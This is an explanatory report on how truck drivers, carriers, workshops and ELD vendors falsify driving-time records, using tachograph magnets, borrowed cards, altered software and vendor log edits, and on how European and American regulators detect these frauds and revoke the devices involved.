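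Ghosting is harder to detect in mainland Europe, where a driver might work from depots in France, Belgium and the Netherlands on consecutive days. The driver card should make ghosting harder to commit everywhere, except where a driver can split the day between a card and a paper chart.

### Why convictions are a biased sample

Convictions cover only the offences that officers can find and prove. The radio-controlled devices in the survey were hidden in the tachograph's wiring. The driver could use a key fob to lower the recorded speed, stop the recording or return everything to normal before an inspection. Only six convictions involved these devices, although intelligence suggested that their use was becoming widespread.

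An officer who caught a truck speeding on radar might still not get a conviction without finding the tampering device, because the tachograph was sealed, seemed correctly calibrated and contradicted the radar. Devices that worked better were less likely to appear in the survey. Officers usually discovered tampering because the recorded distance was impossible, as when a record showed only 600 km for a trip from Dundee to Southampton.

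Most convictions in the survey were for procedural fraud, but its share of all fraud may have been different. Anderson reports a consensus estimate among informed people in Britain that perhaps 5–10% of drivers were persistent offenders and about half offended occasionally. The persistent offenders tended to work for particular carriers. When inspectors closely examined those carriers' vehicles, they found signs of past tampering on 20–40% of them, such as damaged seals or suspiciously loose wiring.

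### Magnets at the motion sensor

The digital tachograph's encrypted link defeats the old devices in the cable, but a magnet can interfere with the sensor itself. The sensor detects the gearbox turning magnetically, so a strong magnet beside it can hide the movement. The sensor then sends a properly encrypted signal that the truck is standing still.

Drivers' use of magnets to falsify tachograph records became public in the Netherlands in 2008, after a driver faced dismissal for refusing to use a magnet and his union spoke out (de Jong, 2008, *Dutch drivers use magnets to commit digitach fraud*). The union suggested that the practice was widespread, but almost all the officials de Jong spoke to disagreed. Some drivers may have wanted only to move a truck a short distance, such as 100 yards to a loading bay, without interrupting their recorded rest.

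Magnets could also endanger the truck. De Jong reported that a magnet might make some automatic gearboxes shift down to first gear, and that a very strong one might disable the anti-lock brakes or apply the parking brake.

A magnet works from outside the sensor, so the driver does not have to break a seal. The main sign of tampering is a record that contradicts what the truck was doing. When officers stopped a truck in Lancashire, England, they found that its tachograph had recorded no driving as it entered the check site, and then found a magnet on the sensor. The driver's fine, costs and surcharge came to £200, according to Commercial Motor's *Tampering with evidence* (2010).

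Even if the driver removes the magnet before the check, the speed record can still show that it was used. No truck can brake from 80 km/h to zero in a second, and the European Commission's *Impact Assessment on measures enhancing the effectiveness and efficiency of the tachograph* (2011) lists such unrealistic changes of speed among the signs of manipulation. But this evidence does not last long, because the unit keeps detailed speeds for only the last 24 hours of movement.

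Police in the English Midlands found magnets on 30% of the foreign trucks they targeted in early 2010. They had chosen trucks they suspected, mainly from Eastern Europe, so the figure does not apply to foreign trucks in general. Magnets are still in use. Newpost.gr's *Συνελήφθη οδηγός φορτηγού στην Ελευσίνα για επέμβαση στον ταχογράφο* (2026) reports that a driver was arrested in November 2026 over a magnet in Elefsina, near Athens.

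### False movement with genuine encryption

*Monitoring and Metering* describes a more elaborate device, a box that imitates a gearbox and feeds the tachograph's sensor false movement. The driver takes the sensor off the real gearbox and puts it in the box, which has its own sensor to follow the truck's true movement. On command, the box reproduces that movement exactly, leaves part of it out or stops completely.

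In the earlier example, a truck's gearbox produces 640,000 pulses over 80 km. If the box reproduces three-quarters of the movement, the tachograph's sensor detects 480,000 pulses, encrypts the data and sends it to the vehicle unit. The unit decrypts it successfully and records 60 km. If the box reproduces none of the movement, the unit records a stationary truck, and the driver can select rest.

Anderson comments that "secure sensing is harder than it looks". Every cryptographic check succeeds in both cases because nobody has changed the message. Encryption protects the message but can't show that the sensor was measuring the truck's own gearbox, so a longer key or a better cipher would make no difference.

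Encryption still helped because it forced cheats to tamper with the sensor itself, which meant getting past a seal. But according to the European Commission's 2011 assessment, the EU set no minimum standard for these seals, some were fragile and easy to forge, and anyone could buy fakes online.

Some carriers added to the confusion by sealing new devices that the law exempted from sealing, to avoid fines from officers who did not know about the exemption. Officers at the roadside also have trouble seeing the sensor and any device near it because both are hard to reach, though an honest workshop can inspect them properly.

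### Borrowed and duplicate cards

Two European enforcement bodies, the police network TISPOL and the inspectors' group Euro Contrôle Route, estimated for the Commission that misuse of driver cards made up around 40% of digital tachograph fraud, and magnets and similar devices around 30%. The Commission had no hard data to check these estimates against, and they are subject to the same bias as the British survey, since officers can only classify the fraud they find.

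The simplest card fraud is to borrow another driver's card. Anderson notes that some drivers have a friend who rarely needs one, such as a friend who usually drives a small van. Others get a second card by reporting the first as lost or by applying in another country. In his example, a driver named Jean Moulin may have one card as a resident of Toulouse and another as a resident of Antwerp.

The vehicle unit can't identify who inserted a card. If a driver uses their own card from 06:00 to 10:30 and a friend's from 10:30 to 15:00, each card records four and a half hours of driving, which is legal without a break. The driver has actually driven for nine hours without a break, but both files carry valid signatures.

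The vehicle unit records both cards and the time of the change. This record looks suspicious if an officer finds only one person in the cab, although the driver can say that a colleague got out at the last stop. The officer has a stronger case if the second card is still in the cab or there is proof that its owner was somewhere else.

Fraud using another person's card can last for years. Police near Bamberg, Germany, caught a 25-year-old who had used two cards for years, one of them his grandfather's, according to the local news report *Lkw-Kontrolle bei Bamberg*. Transport Online's *Ernstige tachograaffraude bij transportcontrole Den Haag* (2026) describes a driver whom officers in The Hague found using someone else's card in October 2026. He could not account for his own driving and rest times.

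Drivers can also leave the card slot empty, but this is easier to detect because the unit logs any driving without a card. Transport Online's *Illegale tachograaf en zestien ritten zonder chauffeurskaart kosten chauffeur 14.500 euro* (November 2026) reports that Danish police fined the driver of a German-registered truck 108,000 kroner (about €14,500) after finding an illegal tachograph and 16 trips without a card.

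### Destroyed cards

A driver whose card holds incriminating records can destroy its chip with an electric current and report that it has failed. The driver may then work for up to 15 days without a card while waiting for a replacement. Static electricity destroys perhaps 1% of cards a year, so a single failure is weak evidence of tampering. Anderson considers it hard to prosecute drivers who do this occasionally.

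The vehicle units still have their own copies. But if the driver used four trucks in the previous fortnight, the evidence is spread over four units, and a roadside officer can read only one of them. The others may be in different countries. The carrier should have downloaded the data from all four, but it may have wanted the driver to do the extra driving.

The failed card and the application for a new one are also traces. An issuing authority can notice a driver whose cards keep failing. It could also examine the chips. One British bank opened a specialist laboratory to do this when customers brought in suspicious numbers of failed smartcards.

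### Dishonest workshops

A dishonest mechanic with a workshop card can falsify a record without defeating any security feature. This leaves a trace mainly in the unit's log of calibrations and clock changes, but another workshop would also find a false calibration constant if it measured the vehicle again.

When the authorities chose workshops to service digital tachographs, they drew on those that had serviced the older type and tried to exclude any with a history of fraud. The European Commission estimated that about 30% had one. But an honest workshop can later become close to a carrier that brings it a lot of business. Inspectors worried most about carriers that owned the workshop calibrating their tachographs, a problem that seemed particularly pronounced in Germany.

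Ordinary audits rarely caught such fraud. The Commission thought it more effective for an inspector to order a second calibration immediately after the first and compare the results. The Netherlands did this at random, by calling the nearest available inspector to the workshop.

### A second source of motion data

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre studied attacks on the digital tachograph. In response to its report, *Commission Regulation (EU) No 1266/2009* (2009) changed the technical requirements. Since 1 October 2012, new tachographs have had to compare the motion sensor's data with at least one independent source. Their sensors must also either be immune to magnetic fields or cause the unit to log a fault when a field disturbs them.

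The second source is often the anti-lock braking system, which measures how fast the wheels turn. When a driver uses a magnet to hide half an hour of motorway driving, the motion sensor detects no movement while the anti-lock system detects turning wheels. If this mismatch lasts for more than one uninterrupted minute, the unit logs a "vehicle motion conflict" with its start and end times and the number of any card in the slot.

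The unit stores the longest conflict for each of the last ten days on which one occurred, and the five longest of the past year. It does not write them to the driver card, so an inspector who stops the same driver in another truck will not see them. *Do you feel lucky*, an article from the British engineering society SOE, quotes an expert who finds fraud easier to detect on tachographs with the second signal. Faults in the braking system's records can also be a clue.

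The new check worked best against devices that hid all of a truck's movement. The regulation requires an alarm when the motion sensor reports zero speed and the second source reports movement. The alarm is optional when both report movement but at different speeds, and only some units can compare the speeds. If the second source shows only whether the truck is moving, a device that hides a quarter of the distance causes no conflict. A movement of less than a minute, such as a shunt to a loading bay, does not trigger the alarm either.

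The regulation also did not require owners to replace digital tachographs that still worked, and more than 1.5 million vehicles already had one by 2010. The European Commission's *TRACE II Tachograph Enforcement Guidance* (2023) lists the 2012 design as the third version of the first digital generation, and the two earlier versions could stay in use until the retrofits of 2024. The Commission wrote in 2011 that the change made manipulation more complicated "but not impossible".

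In 2009 the EU also explicitly banned manipulation devices and required member countries to check for them. According to Anderson, the ban covers devices that alter data "prior to encryption", so it includes the imitation gearbox.

### Sharing data on cards

The 2009 regulation also dealt with duplicate cards by calling for countries to exchange data electronically. An authority that receives an application can use a messaging system called TACHOnet to check whether another country has already issued the applicant a card. The system also holds information on cards that drivers have reported lost or stolen.

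TACHOnet had large gaps at first. In 2011, Portugal and Denmark had not yet connected to it, and Lithuania answered fewer than 70% of requests. Countries have had to share their data since 2018, but matching people by name remains difficult. Anderson points out that a driver may leave out a middle name when applying for a card in a second country.

Better data sharing can stop a driver from getting two cards, but not from borrowing someone else's. In the Bamberg case, no search for duplicates would have flagged the grandfather's card, because he was a real person with only one card.

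### From magnets to altered software

By 2018, the Dutch transport inspectorate, ILT, thought that fraud had moved inside the vehicle unit. Its report from that December, *Fraude met tachografen staat handhaving rij- en rusttijden in de weg*, describes magnets and borrowed cards as simple frauds that had been easy to find. Newer methods used altered circuit boards and software. Roadside checks revealed little or nothing of these, and some were found only after a lengthy examination.

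A second motion source offers little protection against altered software, because the software can ignore both sources. If the altered unit still has its original private key, it can also validly sign the false record. Type approval does not prevent this either, because the alteration happens after the authority has approved the model.

ILT's criminal investigation in 2017 and 2018 examined five manipulated tachographs that an approved fitter had installed in trucks. The owner had bought them from an Eastern European company. The fitter was supposed to examine and calibrate each device and report any manipulation to the Dutch vehicle authority, but did not report any of the five. ILT complained that it could not easily pursue fitters and suppliers, because Dutch law did not punish possession of a manipulated tachograph.

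ILT had been detecting fewer driving-hours offences. More drivers may have been obeying the rules, but ILT thought hidden fraud might also explain the decline.

Bert van Voorthuizen, an inspector at the Dutch transport inspectorate (ILT), compared the work to hide and seek. When inspectors learn of a new method, they find manipulation in up to 30% of checks. The rate drops as carriers switch to another method and rises again once inspectors identify it. trans.info's *Authorities in Netherlands calculate annual losses caused by tachograph manipulation* quotes him and says a manipulation usually costs about €3,000, which a carrier can soon earn back. ILT estimated that the fraud costs Dutch society €700–800 million a year.

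### A hidden switch in a new truck

Even new trucks can have modified tachographs. Probably in late 2025, German motorway police and transport inspectors stopped a truck that had first been registered less than two weeks earlier. The recorded driving and rest times looked irregular, and the tachograph's power consumption suggested that someone had modified it. A specialist workshop took the device apart and confirmed the modification.

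The inspectors then searched the cab and found a hidden switch wired to the tachograph. When they operated it on a test drive, the tachograph recorded rest and displayed 0 km/h while the truck was moving. According to police, the false standstill also turned off the anti-lock brakes, stability control and adaptive cruise control.

The authorities imposed a penalty of €30,000, seized the parts and kept the truck off the road until it was repaired. The driver and the Turkish haulage company denied the allegations, but police said they had already caught the company using an identical manipulation in July. trans.info's *Routine roadside check in Germany ends with €30,000 fine* does not specify the tachograph's generation. A truck registered in Turkey would follow the AETR agreement instead of the EU's equipment rules, so the case is weak evidence about version 2 of the smart tachograph.

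The remote controls of the 1990s are also still in use. In a French case that trans.info reported in 2026, a driver admitted using one to interfere with the tachograph. The truck had actually travelled 634 km, and the authorities demanded a deposit of €3,750.

### How common is manipulation?

The answer depends heavily on which trucks inspectors stop and how closely they look. ILT's report collects several Dutch results. *Manipulating Tachographs On the Rise*, from the European traffic police network ROADPOL, gives totals for two operations across the continent.

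| Check | Manipulations found | Share of trucks |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch part of a Benelux check | 10 among 33 trucks | 30% |
| Zeeland, the Netherlands, October 2017 | 11 among 222 trucks | 5% |
| ROADPOL, October 2020 | 321 among 206,304 trucks | 0.16% |
| ROADPOL, February 2021 | 796 among 240,924 trucks | 0.33% |

The highest share is about 200 times the lowest. Dutch inspectors can pick out suspicious trucks and spend time on them, while a ROADPOL operation covers many offences, from overloading to drunk driving. The Dutch figures also come from small samples. Even if the 33 trucks in the Benelux check had been chosen at random, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 17% to 47%.

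ROADPOL interpreted the doubling between its two operations as an increase in manipulation. The doubling may equally mean that officers had become better at detecting manipulation or had chosen different trucks. The 0.33% figure is best read as a minimum, because a quick check would miss most of the altered software that worried ILT.

Figures from more recent operations tend to combine manipulation with other offences. Police in South Yorkshire stopped 100 vehicles over two weeks and caught 31 drivers who had exceeded their hours or manipulated a tachograph, according to trans.info's *The £5,000 fine threat as UK lorry blitz catches 31 drivers*. Trans.info also reported that officers checked 368 vehicles and found 376 infringements during an inspection week run by the European Labour Authority. The Authority's *Inspection innovations used during road transport inspections* lists manipulation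 as a tachograph offence, along with driving without a card and calibration problems.

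## How are American logs falsified, and what does revocation achieve?

An American carrier that wants a false log may only need to phone its ELD vendor. The vendor usually keeps the log on its own server and writes the software that protects it, so its staff can change the log while the truck is still moving. In Europe, a driver who wants a false record has to tamper with the tachograph, misuse a card or find a dishonest workshop.

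FMCSA's technical rules forbid this, but a vendor that ignores them can rewrite the log and still produce a file that looks genuine.

Vendor fraud also spreads more easily than tampering. A magnet has to be fitted under a truck and falsifies only that truck's record, while a vendor's support desk can alter the logs of every truck that uses its product and leave nothing on the truck for an inspector to find. As early as July 2025, according to Overdrive's *Oregon DOT puts 283 ELD cheats out-of-service*, registered vendors were cold-calling owner-operators (drivers who run their own trucks) to offer "ELD editing".

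### Erased hours and invented co-drivers

FMCSA gave examples of vendor fraud when it took 133 entries off its register on 12 November 2026. Lockridge (2026), in *133 ELDs Revoked as ATA Pushes Certification Reform*, lists three things that some vendors had allegedly done:

- They let carriers phone a support line to erase driving time and create false rest periods for trucks that were on the road.
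- They uploaded falsified logs during roadside inspections.
- They produced logs in which trucks travelled at up to 130 mph, which made the driving time look shorter.

A vendor would save a good deal of work by falsifying the log only at an inspection. The carrier's dispatchers could keep an accurate log, which they need to plan loads, and the vendor could prepare a version showing no violations for the few days the inspector asks for.

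Another method is to invent a second driver. FreightWaves' *Video shows ‘ghost co-driver’ added to trucker’s ELD to skirt HOS rules* describes a recording in which a driver gets an alert that a representative is logging him off to edit his log. The vendor, ELD Rider, then calls him to confirm that the representative has added a co-driver. When he logs back in, he has almost 10 hours of driving left that day and about 68 hours before he must take 34 hours off.

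To falsify an American log, someone only has to type in the name of an invented co-driver, whereas European ghosting required hidden charts or a borrowed card. The false entry also makes it plausible that the truck hardly ever stops, since with two real drivers, one may drive while the other sleeps in the berth.

A photograph in Garner-Bunch (2026), *Cracking down on fraud*, shows FMCSA's head, Derek Barrs, in a truck, watching a driver demonstrate how an ELD vendor can reset the driver's log.

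### Why hidden hours make a truck too fast

A vendor can erase driving time from a log, but the truck has still covered the distance, so the log shows the same miles driven in fewer hours.

Suppose a truck covers 1,040 miles in 16 hours of driving, an average of 65 mph. The driver has exceeded the American limit by five hours. Dividing the distance by the driving time that remains in the log gives the speed the log implies.

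| Driving erased | Driving left in the log | Implied average speed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 hours | 65 mph |
| 2 hours | 14 hours | 74 mph |
| 5 hours | 11 hours | 95 mph |
| 8 hours | 8 hours | 130 mph |

The vendor must erase at least five hours to make the day look legal, and the log then shows a loaded truck averaging 95 mph. A log would show the 130 mph in FMCSA's example if someone erased half the driving time of a truck that averaged 65 mph.

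Smaller frauds are much harder to detect. A driver who covers 720 miles in 12 hours has averaged 60 mph and is one hour over the limit. If the vendor erases that hour, the log shows 11 hours at about 65 mph, which is a normal speed. A computer could easily search logs for impossible speeds, but it would catch only the larger frauds.

A more careful vendor could also change the positions and odometer readings, but the log would then not match the truck's dashboard, and perhaps not the fuel receipts and toll records. A ghost co-driver avoids this mismatch because all 16 hours of driving stay in the log, with eight assigned to each name. The average speed stays at 65 mph, and neither driver appears to have exceeded the limit.

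### The allegations against Extra Mile International

The most detailed account of such a service comes from a court case in Illinois. About half a dozen former drivers for Extra Mile International, a carrier near Chicago with 207 trucks, have made sworn declarations about how it handled their logs. According to Overdrive's *Chicago-area fleet Extra Mile International ran massive ELD cheating network* (2026), the drivers described a group on the messaging app Telegram where people who called themselves the carrier's log department could add hours to a driver's log. One driver said his dispatcher told him to download the app so the company could "fix" his hours. Another said he was told the group could reset his 70-hour limit without the 34 hours off duty required by law.

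Such a reset is valuable even if the driver then obeys every daily limit. In 34 hours, a driver can fit in 11 hours of driving, a 10-hour rest and another 11 hours of driving, with a half-hour break in each shift. At 60 mph, that is 1,320 extra miles.

The declarations and the attached screenshots implicate Phoenix ELD and Log365, a company under the same ownership that never registered a device with FMCSA. On 29 May 2025, the court ordered Phoenix and the carrier, Extra Mile, to preserve the logs and the Telegram messages about them. Extra Mile's lawyers replied that the carrier could not do so because Phoenix controlled the platform. In August they said the Telegram communications were outsourced to a company in Serbia. A few weeks later, Extra Mile's managing partner testified that he was the sole owner of that company, but said he was only listed as the owner and had no involvement in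 it. He also said he didn't know whether Log365 had been able to alter his drivers' logs.

These are still allegations. All the drivers say the company fired them, so they may have a grudge. A representative of Extra Mile's safety department told Overdrive that departing drivers tell "all kinds of stories" without proof, though he had not worked there at the time. But the drivers gave their accounts under oath, and several describe the same arrangement in similar terms. The missing records could settle much of the dispute, and Extra Mile faced a contempt hearing in April 2026 for failing to produce them.

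FMCSA had already revoked Phoenix ELD in October 2025. Overdrive's *Phoenix ELD revoked by FMCSA* reports that the agency gave only its standard reason, that the company had failed to meet the minimum requirements. The revocation therefore does not confirm what the drivers said.

If the drivers are right, the ELD did not give them the protection that FMCSA promised in 2015. When a carrier can erase violations from the log, the driver has no electronic record to show that the carrier pressed him to break the limits, and after a crash the log would make him look well rested.

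Drivers have made similar claims about a second carrier, Prime Route. Overdrive's *ELD registry cleanup* describes a video of a Prime Route driver calling a dispatcher to add hours to his clock. According to Overdrive's *Prime Route responds to ELD cheating allegations*, the carrier did not answer the allegations in detail and said it could not disclose information about contractors unless legally required. FMCSA revoked the device in the video, Last Minute ELD, in July 2026.

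A carrier can also cheat without a vendor's help by running two ELDs in one truck. Drivers used to keep a spare paper logbook under the seat, and inspectors have seen signs that some operators now do the same with ELDs. Each device can be accurate for the time the driver is logged in to it, but neither shows the driver's whole day. A European driver with a card and a paper chart can split the record in the same way.

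### Attackers from outside

The frauds described so far involve people who already have access to the log. An ELD can also give strangers access, because it connects the truck's internal network to a phone or the internet. In *Commercial Vehicle Electronic Logging Device Security* (2024), Jake Jepson, Rik Chatterjee and Jeremy Daily of Colorado State University found that an attacker within wireless range of a vulnerable ELD could replace its software and send messages to the truck's own systems. They also showed how malicious software might spread from one truck's ELD to another's.

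The researchers studied particular devices, so their results don't show how many registered ELDs have the same weaknesses. An outside criminal might want to steal data, disrupt deliveries or interfere with a moving truck but, unlike a carrier, would gain little from falsifying a driver's hours. Carriers want protection against such attacks, so market pressure should do more to prevent them than to prevent false logs.

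However, Ben Wilkens, director of cybersecurity at the National Motor Freight Traffic Association (NMFTA), an American freight trade group, warns in *The Hidden Problem Behind FMCSA's ELD Revocations* (2026) that many ELDs sold under different brands run on the same underlying software. If one of these products has a security hole, dozens of others may have it too, and removing a single brand from the register would leave the rest in use.

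### How FMCSA removes a device

Appendix A to FMCSA's ELD rules gives vendors a chance to defend themselves before removal. Its section on the register, reproduced in *ELD Registration and Certification*, sets out these steps:

1. FMCSA sends the vendor a written notice with its reasons and any corrections the vendor must make to stay on the register.
2. The vendor has 30 days to reply. It can argue that FMCSA has the facts wrong, or explain how it will correct the faults. If it does not reply, FMCSA removes the device.
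3. If the vendor replies in time, FMCSA withdraws, changes or confirms the notice.
4. The vendor then has 60 days to make any corrections that FMCSA still requires. If it fails, FMCSA removes the device.
5. Within 30 days of removal, the vendor can ask for a review by a senior FMCSA official, whose decision is final.

A vendor that ignores the notice therefore loses its place on the register after 30 days. One that replies but then fails to correct the faults can stay on for up to 90 days, plus the time FMCSA takes to consider the reply. Carriers can keep buying the device in the meantime.

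In a typical notice, *Removed ELDs December 30 2025* (2025), FMCSA told carriers to stop using five revoked ELDs and return to paper logs or logging software. It gave them up to 60 days to replace the devices with ones from the register.

During those 60 days, FMCSA encourages inspectors not to cite drivers for lacking a registered ELD. Inspectors should instead ask for the paper log or the logging software, or read the display of the revoked ELD as a backup. That makes sense if the device's only fault is that it cannot send files properly, but much less sense if the vendor has been rewriting the logs, because the display may show the false version.

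After the deadline, a driver who still uses the revoked ELD counts as having no ELD. Inspectors can cite the driver for having no record of duty status and issue an out-of-service order. For the devices removed on 12 November 2026, the 60-day period ends in the second week of January 2027.

### How many devices has FMCSA removed?

FMCSA revoked 38 ELDs in 2025, according to FreightWaves' *FMCSA keeps pressure on non-compliant ELD vendors*. That was over 80% more than the year before, which implies about 21 in 2024. The pace then rose sharply. The table lists the main removals, and its running totals include smaller ones between those dates.

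| Date | Removed | Revoked since January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, whole year | 38 | 38 |
| 13 January 2026 | 4 | 42 |
| 20 May 2026 | 12 | 79 |
| 9 July 2026 | 10 | 90 |
| 6 August 2026 | 5 | 95 |
| 12 November 2026 | 133 (121 revoked, 12 withdrawn by vendors) | At least 216 |

The last total adds the 121 November revocations to the 95 that Overdrive's *FMCSA revokes 5 ELDs* reported in August. It would be higher if FMCSA revoked any devices between those dates, and it may count a device twice if FMCSA revoked it twice. Including the 12 voluntary withdrawals would bring all removals to at least 228.

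FMCSA removed more entries on that one day than in the previous 19 months. It could have found much more fraud, or a faster way to deal with fraud it already suspected. Since one product can have several entries, the 133 entries may represent far fewer products.

### Do revoked vendors come back?

A truck driver fell asleep and crashed at Terrell, Texas, killing five people. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates serious transport accidents, found that he had been on duty for about 47.8 hours. His ELD came from a vendor called Ontime Logs. FMCSA revoked that device in November 2025, but the same company had a second one on the register, under its own name, which FMCSA did not revoke until 9 July 2026.

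The lawyers for the Extra Mile drivers linked Phoenix to nine other ELDs with the same business address in Cheyenne, Wyoming, all set up by the same person. Two brands that shared Phoenix's address and ownership, Dragon ELD and Action ELD, stayed on the register until 20 May 2026, according to Overdrive's *FMCSA pulls another dozen ELDs from registry* (2026). FMCSA had revoked Phoenix about seven months earlier. Extra Mile changed ELDs several times as FMCSA revoked them, according to Overdrive's *'White label' ELD cheater network uncovered in NMFTA research*.

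NMFTA tried to measure how common such families are by using AI to compare the documents that vendors had submitted to FMCSA. It found more than 1,000 registered ELDs, about 75% of which were "white-label" products that share core technology but carry different brand names. Some companies had over 100 identical entries. NMFTA's chief operating officer, Joe Ohr, calls such products chameleon ELDs, after the "chameleon carriers" that switch to a new registration when their safety record gets too bad.

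White labels can be legitimate, as when a company that builds a good ELD but has no sales staff licenses it to one that does. Ohr accepts this and stresses that the 75% is not the share of carriers or drivers who cheat. He considers the big vendors honest, and they supply the largest carriers and many small ones, so white-label devices may be in a much smaller share of trucks. Comparing documents could also overstate the number of copies, because vendors with different software often buy the same adapter.

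Removing one device at a time achieves little. From January 2025 to early August 2026, FMCSA revoked an average of five devices a month. At that rate, removing a family of 100 identical entries would have taken 20 months, and a carrier could have switched to another entry each time its own was revoked. The November removals were on a more suitable scale. If the register still held about 1,000 entries, FMCSA removed roughly an eighth of them in a day.

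If a company has sold 50 white-label versions of an ELD and one turns out to allow cheating, Ohr thinks FMCSA should go further and revoke all 50. This is persuasive when the fault is in the shared software. But if one brand's support staff did the cheating, another brand that uses the same software may have done nothing wrong. The removal procedure also entitles each vendor to be given reasons and to respond. FMCSA could send all 50 notices on the same day, but it would need evidence that applied to every product.

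To keep selling after revocation, a dishonest vendor must find a new name, register again and persuade its customers to move. But Appendix A's removal procedure includes no fine for the vendor, and customers who buy false logs from it have good reason to follow it.

### Why some devices return to the register

FMCSA puts a device back on the list if the vendor corrects all the faults the agency has identified. It reinstated Forza ELD about a week after the November removals, while more than 100 other devices stayed off, according to FleetOwner's *FMCSA reinstates Forza ELD after temporary removal from approved device list* (2026). In late 2025, it revoked eight devices within two weeks and soon reinstated two of them, according to Heavy Duty Trucking.

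This is fair to a vendor whose ELD had a technical fault, such as software that recorded positions wrongly, because an update can fix it. An update is a weaker remedy when a vendor's staff have been altering logs on request, because they can start again once the device is back on the list. FMCSA revoked PremierRide Logs, reinstated it, then revoked it again in July 2026.

The public can't tell from FMCSA's revocation notices whether a vendor committed fraud or had an innocent software bug. The notices give the same general reason for almost every device, that it failed to meet the minimum requirements of Appendix A. A carrier that used a revoked ELD therefore can't tell from the notice whether its old logs are reliable. The November examples gave the public more detail, but they described only some vendors' conduct.

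Some vendors have complained that they did not understand the decision. Safe ELD said its removal was a surprise and it did not know what it still had to fix, according to Overdrive's *FMCSA's ELD registry cleanup*. Since Appendix A requires FMCSA to give the vendor its reasons in writing, either the notice was unclear or the company understood more than it admitted. Another vendor, First ELD, did not dispute its revocation in May 2026. Its founder said the company was working on the problems FMCSA had identified and expected to return to the registry.

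### What revocation costs honest carriers

When a device is revoked, the vendor may lose its business, and its customers have to replace the equipment. Moonlight ELD, which FMCSA removed in August 2026, was in more than 1,500 trucks belonging to about 300 companies, an average of about five each, according to figures on the vendor's website. A firm of that size is unlikely to employ anyone who can judge ELD software, and it chose the device from a government list. The vendor said it had already withdrawn the device in July.

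Such a firm has 60 days to choose another vendor, install new adapters and teach its drivers a new app. It must choose from the same register, and it may unknowingly pick another device from the same white-label family and have to switch again a few months later.

FreightWaves' *FMCSA pulls three more ELDs from the approved list* contrasts this with Canada, where outside certifiers retest ELDs every year and carriers have a more stable choice of devices. Ohr says Canada does not have the same problem with chameleon ELDs. But Canadian carriers still face revocations, since about a third of the entries on the Canadian list had lost their certification by spring 2026.

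Meanwhile, drivers go back to paper logs. CDLLife covered the May removals under the headline *Truckers back to paper logs as FMCSA removes 12 ELDs* (2026). Where the vendor was falsifying the electronic logs, the return to paper does little extra harm, since a false paper log is no worse than a false electronic one. It may even be a slight improvement, because the driver has to invent the record personally and no digital file makes it look authentic. Honest carriers, however, lose an automatic record of driving time for up to two months, along with the clerical savings that made up most of the ELD's expected benefits.

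### The new vetting process

Until December 2025, a vendor could put a device on the public register with little more than self-certification, and could even re-register a revoked device. According to CDLLife, FMCSA then announced a new process in which staff first check the vendor's contact details and the device's technical specifications and pictures. They then compare the application with lists of active, inactive, revoked and pending devices to look for signs of fraud. Finally, they approve the application, ask for more information, send it for further review or refuse it.

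These checks should stop a vendor that resubmits the same documents under a new name, but they are much less likely to stop one that uses a new address, new photographs and a rewritten manual. FMCSA still doesn't test the software before it lists a device, so a device that allows falsification can pass if its application is well prepared.

The process also came late, when the register had already been open for years. It checks only new applications, so FMCSA has had to deal with existing entries by revocation. It removed three more devices about a week after announcing the new process, according to Overdrive's *FMCSA moves against non-compliant ELDs* (2025), and most of the revocations in the table came later. Many of those devices may have joined the register before the change, so their revocation does not show that the new checks failed. A better test would be how many of the devices approved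 since December 2025 are later revoked.

### What the industry wants

On 16 November 2026, four days after the record removals, the American Trucking Associations (ATA) published *The Road to ELD Certification*, a report by its working group on ELD fraud. The main recommendation of six is to replace self-certification with certification by independent bodies, as in Canada. Lockridge (2026), in *How ATA Wants to Fix ELD Certification*, reports that the plan also calls for better fraud detection and closer oversight of vendors. ATA thinks FMCSA could carry out three of the six recommendations fairly quickly without new regulations, and wants the agency to act without waiting for a new certification system. It cites an analysis by CVSA, the inspectors' alliance, that found higher crash rates among carriers caught tampering with ELDs.

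Independent laboratory testing would make it harder to register 100 copies of one product, since the vendor would have to pay for the tests and the laboratory might notice that the products were the same. But to find a support desk that sells extra hours, someone has to pose as a customer, interview drivers or compare logs with other records after the device is on the market.

Owner-operators have moved closer to ATA on this point. The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association fought compulsory recorders in court twice, but both it and ATA supported removing the 133 devices, according to Guthrie (2026) in *ATA, OOIDA back FMCSA ELD removals*. A small operator can consistently object both to having a recorder in the cab and to competing with carriers whose recorders don't work.

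Stricter certification should also benefit honest vendors, despite the cost of the tests, because they lose customers to rivals that help drivers falsify logs and drive beyond the legal limit.

NMFTA is working on a remedy that doesn't depend on FMCSA. It issues the codes that identify carriers on freight documents, and has begun verifying some of the companies that apply for them. Ohr hopes to combine this vetting with the research on white-label ELDs and offer data on vetted carriers to the brokers who assign loads. A carrier that uses a suspect ELD might then lose work long before FMCSA completes a removal. An honest carrier with the same device could also lose work, and it would have none of the procedural rights that Appendix A gives vendors.

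Some members of Congress introduced the GHOSTRUCK Act in June 2026 to target changes that people abroad make to American drivers' logs, according to FleetOwner's *GHOSTRUCK Act introduced to strengthen ELD record oversight* (2026). The Extra Mile allegations, which involve a Serbian dispatch company, are an example of the practice. But deleting an hour of driving leaves the same gap in the log wherever the editor is, and enforcement would depend on knowing who made the change. A vendor willing to delete driving time could also delete the record of where the edit came from.

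## What can an inspector find at the roadside?

A well-made false record looks legal, so an inspector who reads only the record will probably let the driver go. Inspectors catch such records mainly by comparing them with outside evidence, such as a fuel receipt or the truck's movement. In Europe, they can begin a check before the truck has stopped, because they can query smart tachographs by radio.

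### Reading a tachograph by radio

The officer aims a reader at the middle of an approaching truck's windscreen, from the roadside or from a moving patrol car. The reader sends a short-range 5.8 GHz radio query, and an antenna behind the windscreen sends back an encrypted message. Under the European Commission's technical rules, the tachograph must update this message every 60 seconds, so the data are at most about a minute old.

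According to CORTE, ETF, IRU and SQUARIS Consultants, the officer needs a control card to decode the message. Version 1 of the smart tachograph sends 19 items and version 2 sends 25. They include the number plate and the time. Most of the others could give an officer a reason to stop the truck:

| Data sent | What the officer might suspect |
|---|---|
| Whether a valid driver card is in the slot, and whether anyone has recently driven without one | The driver is hiding hours by leaving the card out |
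| Sensor faults, motion conflicts, power cuts and attempted security breaches | Someone has interfered with the equipment |
| The last two calibrations and the latest clock change | A workshop has falsified the settings |
| Current speed and activity | The tachograph is recording a standstill while the truck is moving |
| Continuous, daily, weekly and fortnightly driving time (version 2 only) | The driver has been at the wheel too long |
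| Time of the last authenticated position (version 2 only) | Someone is jamming or forging satellite signals |

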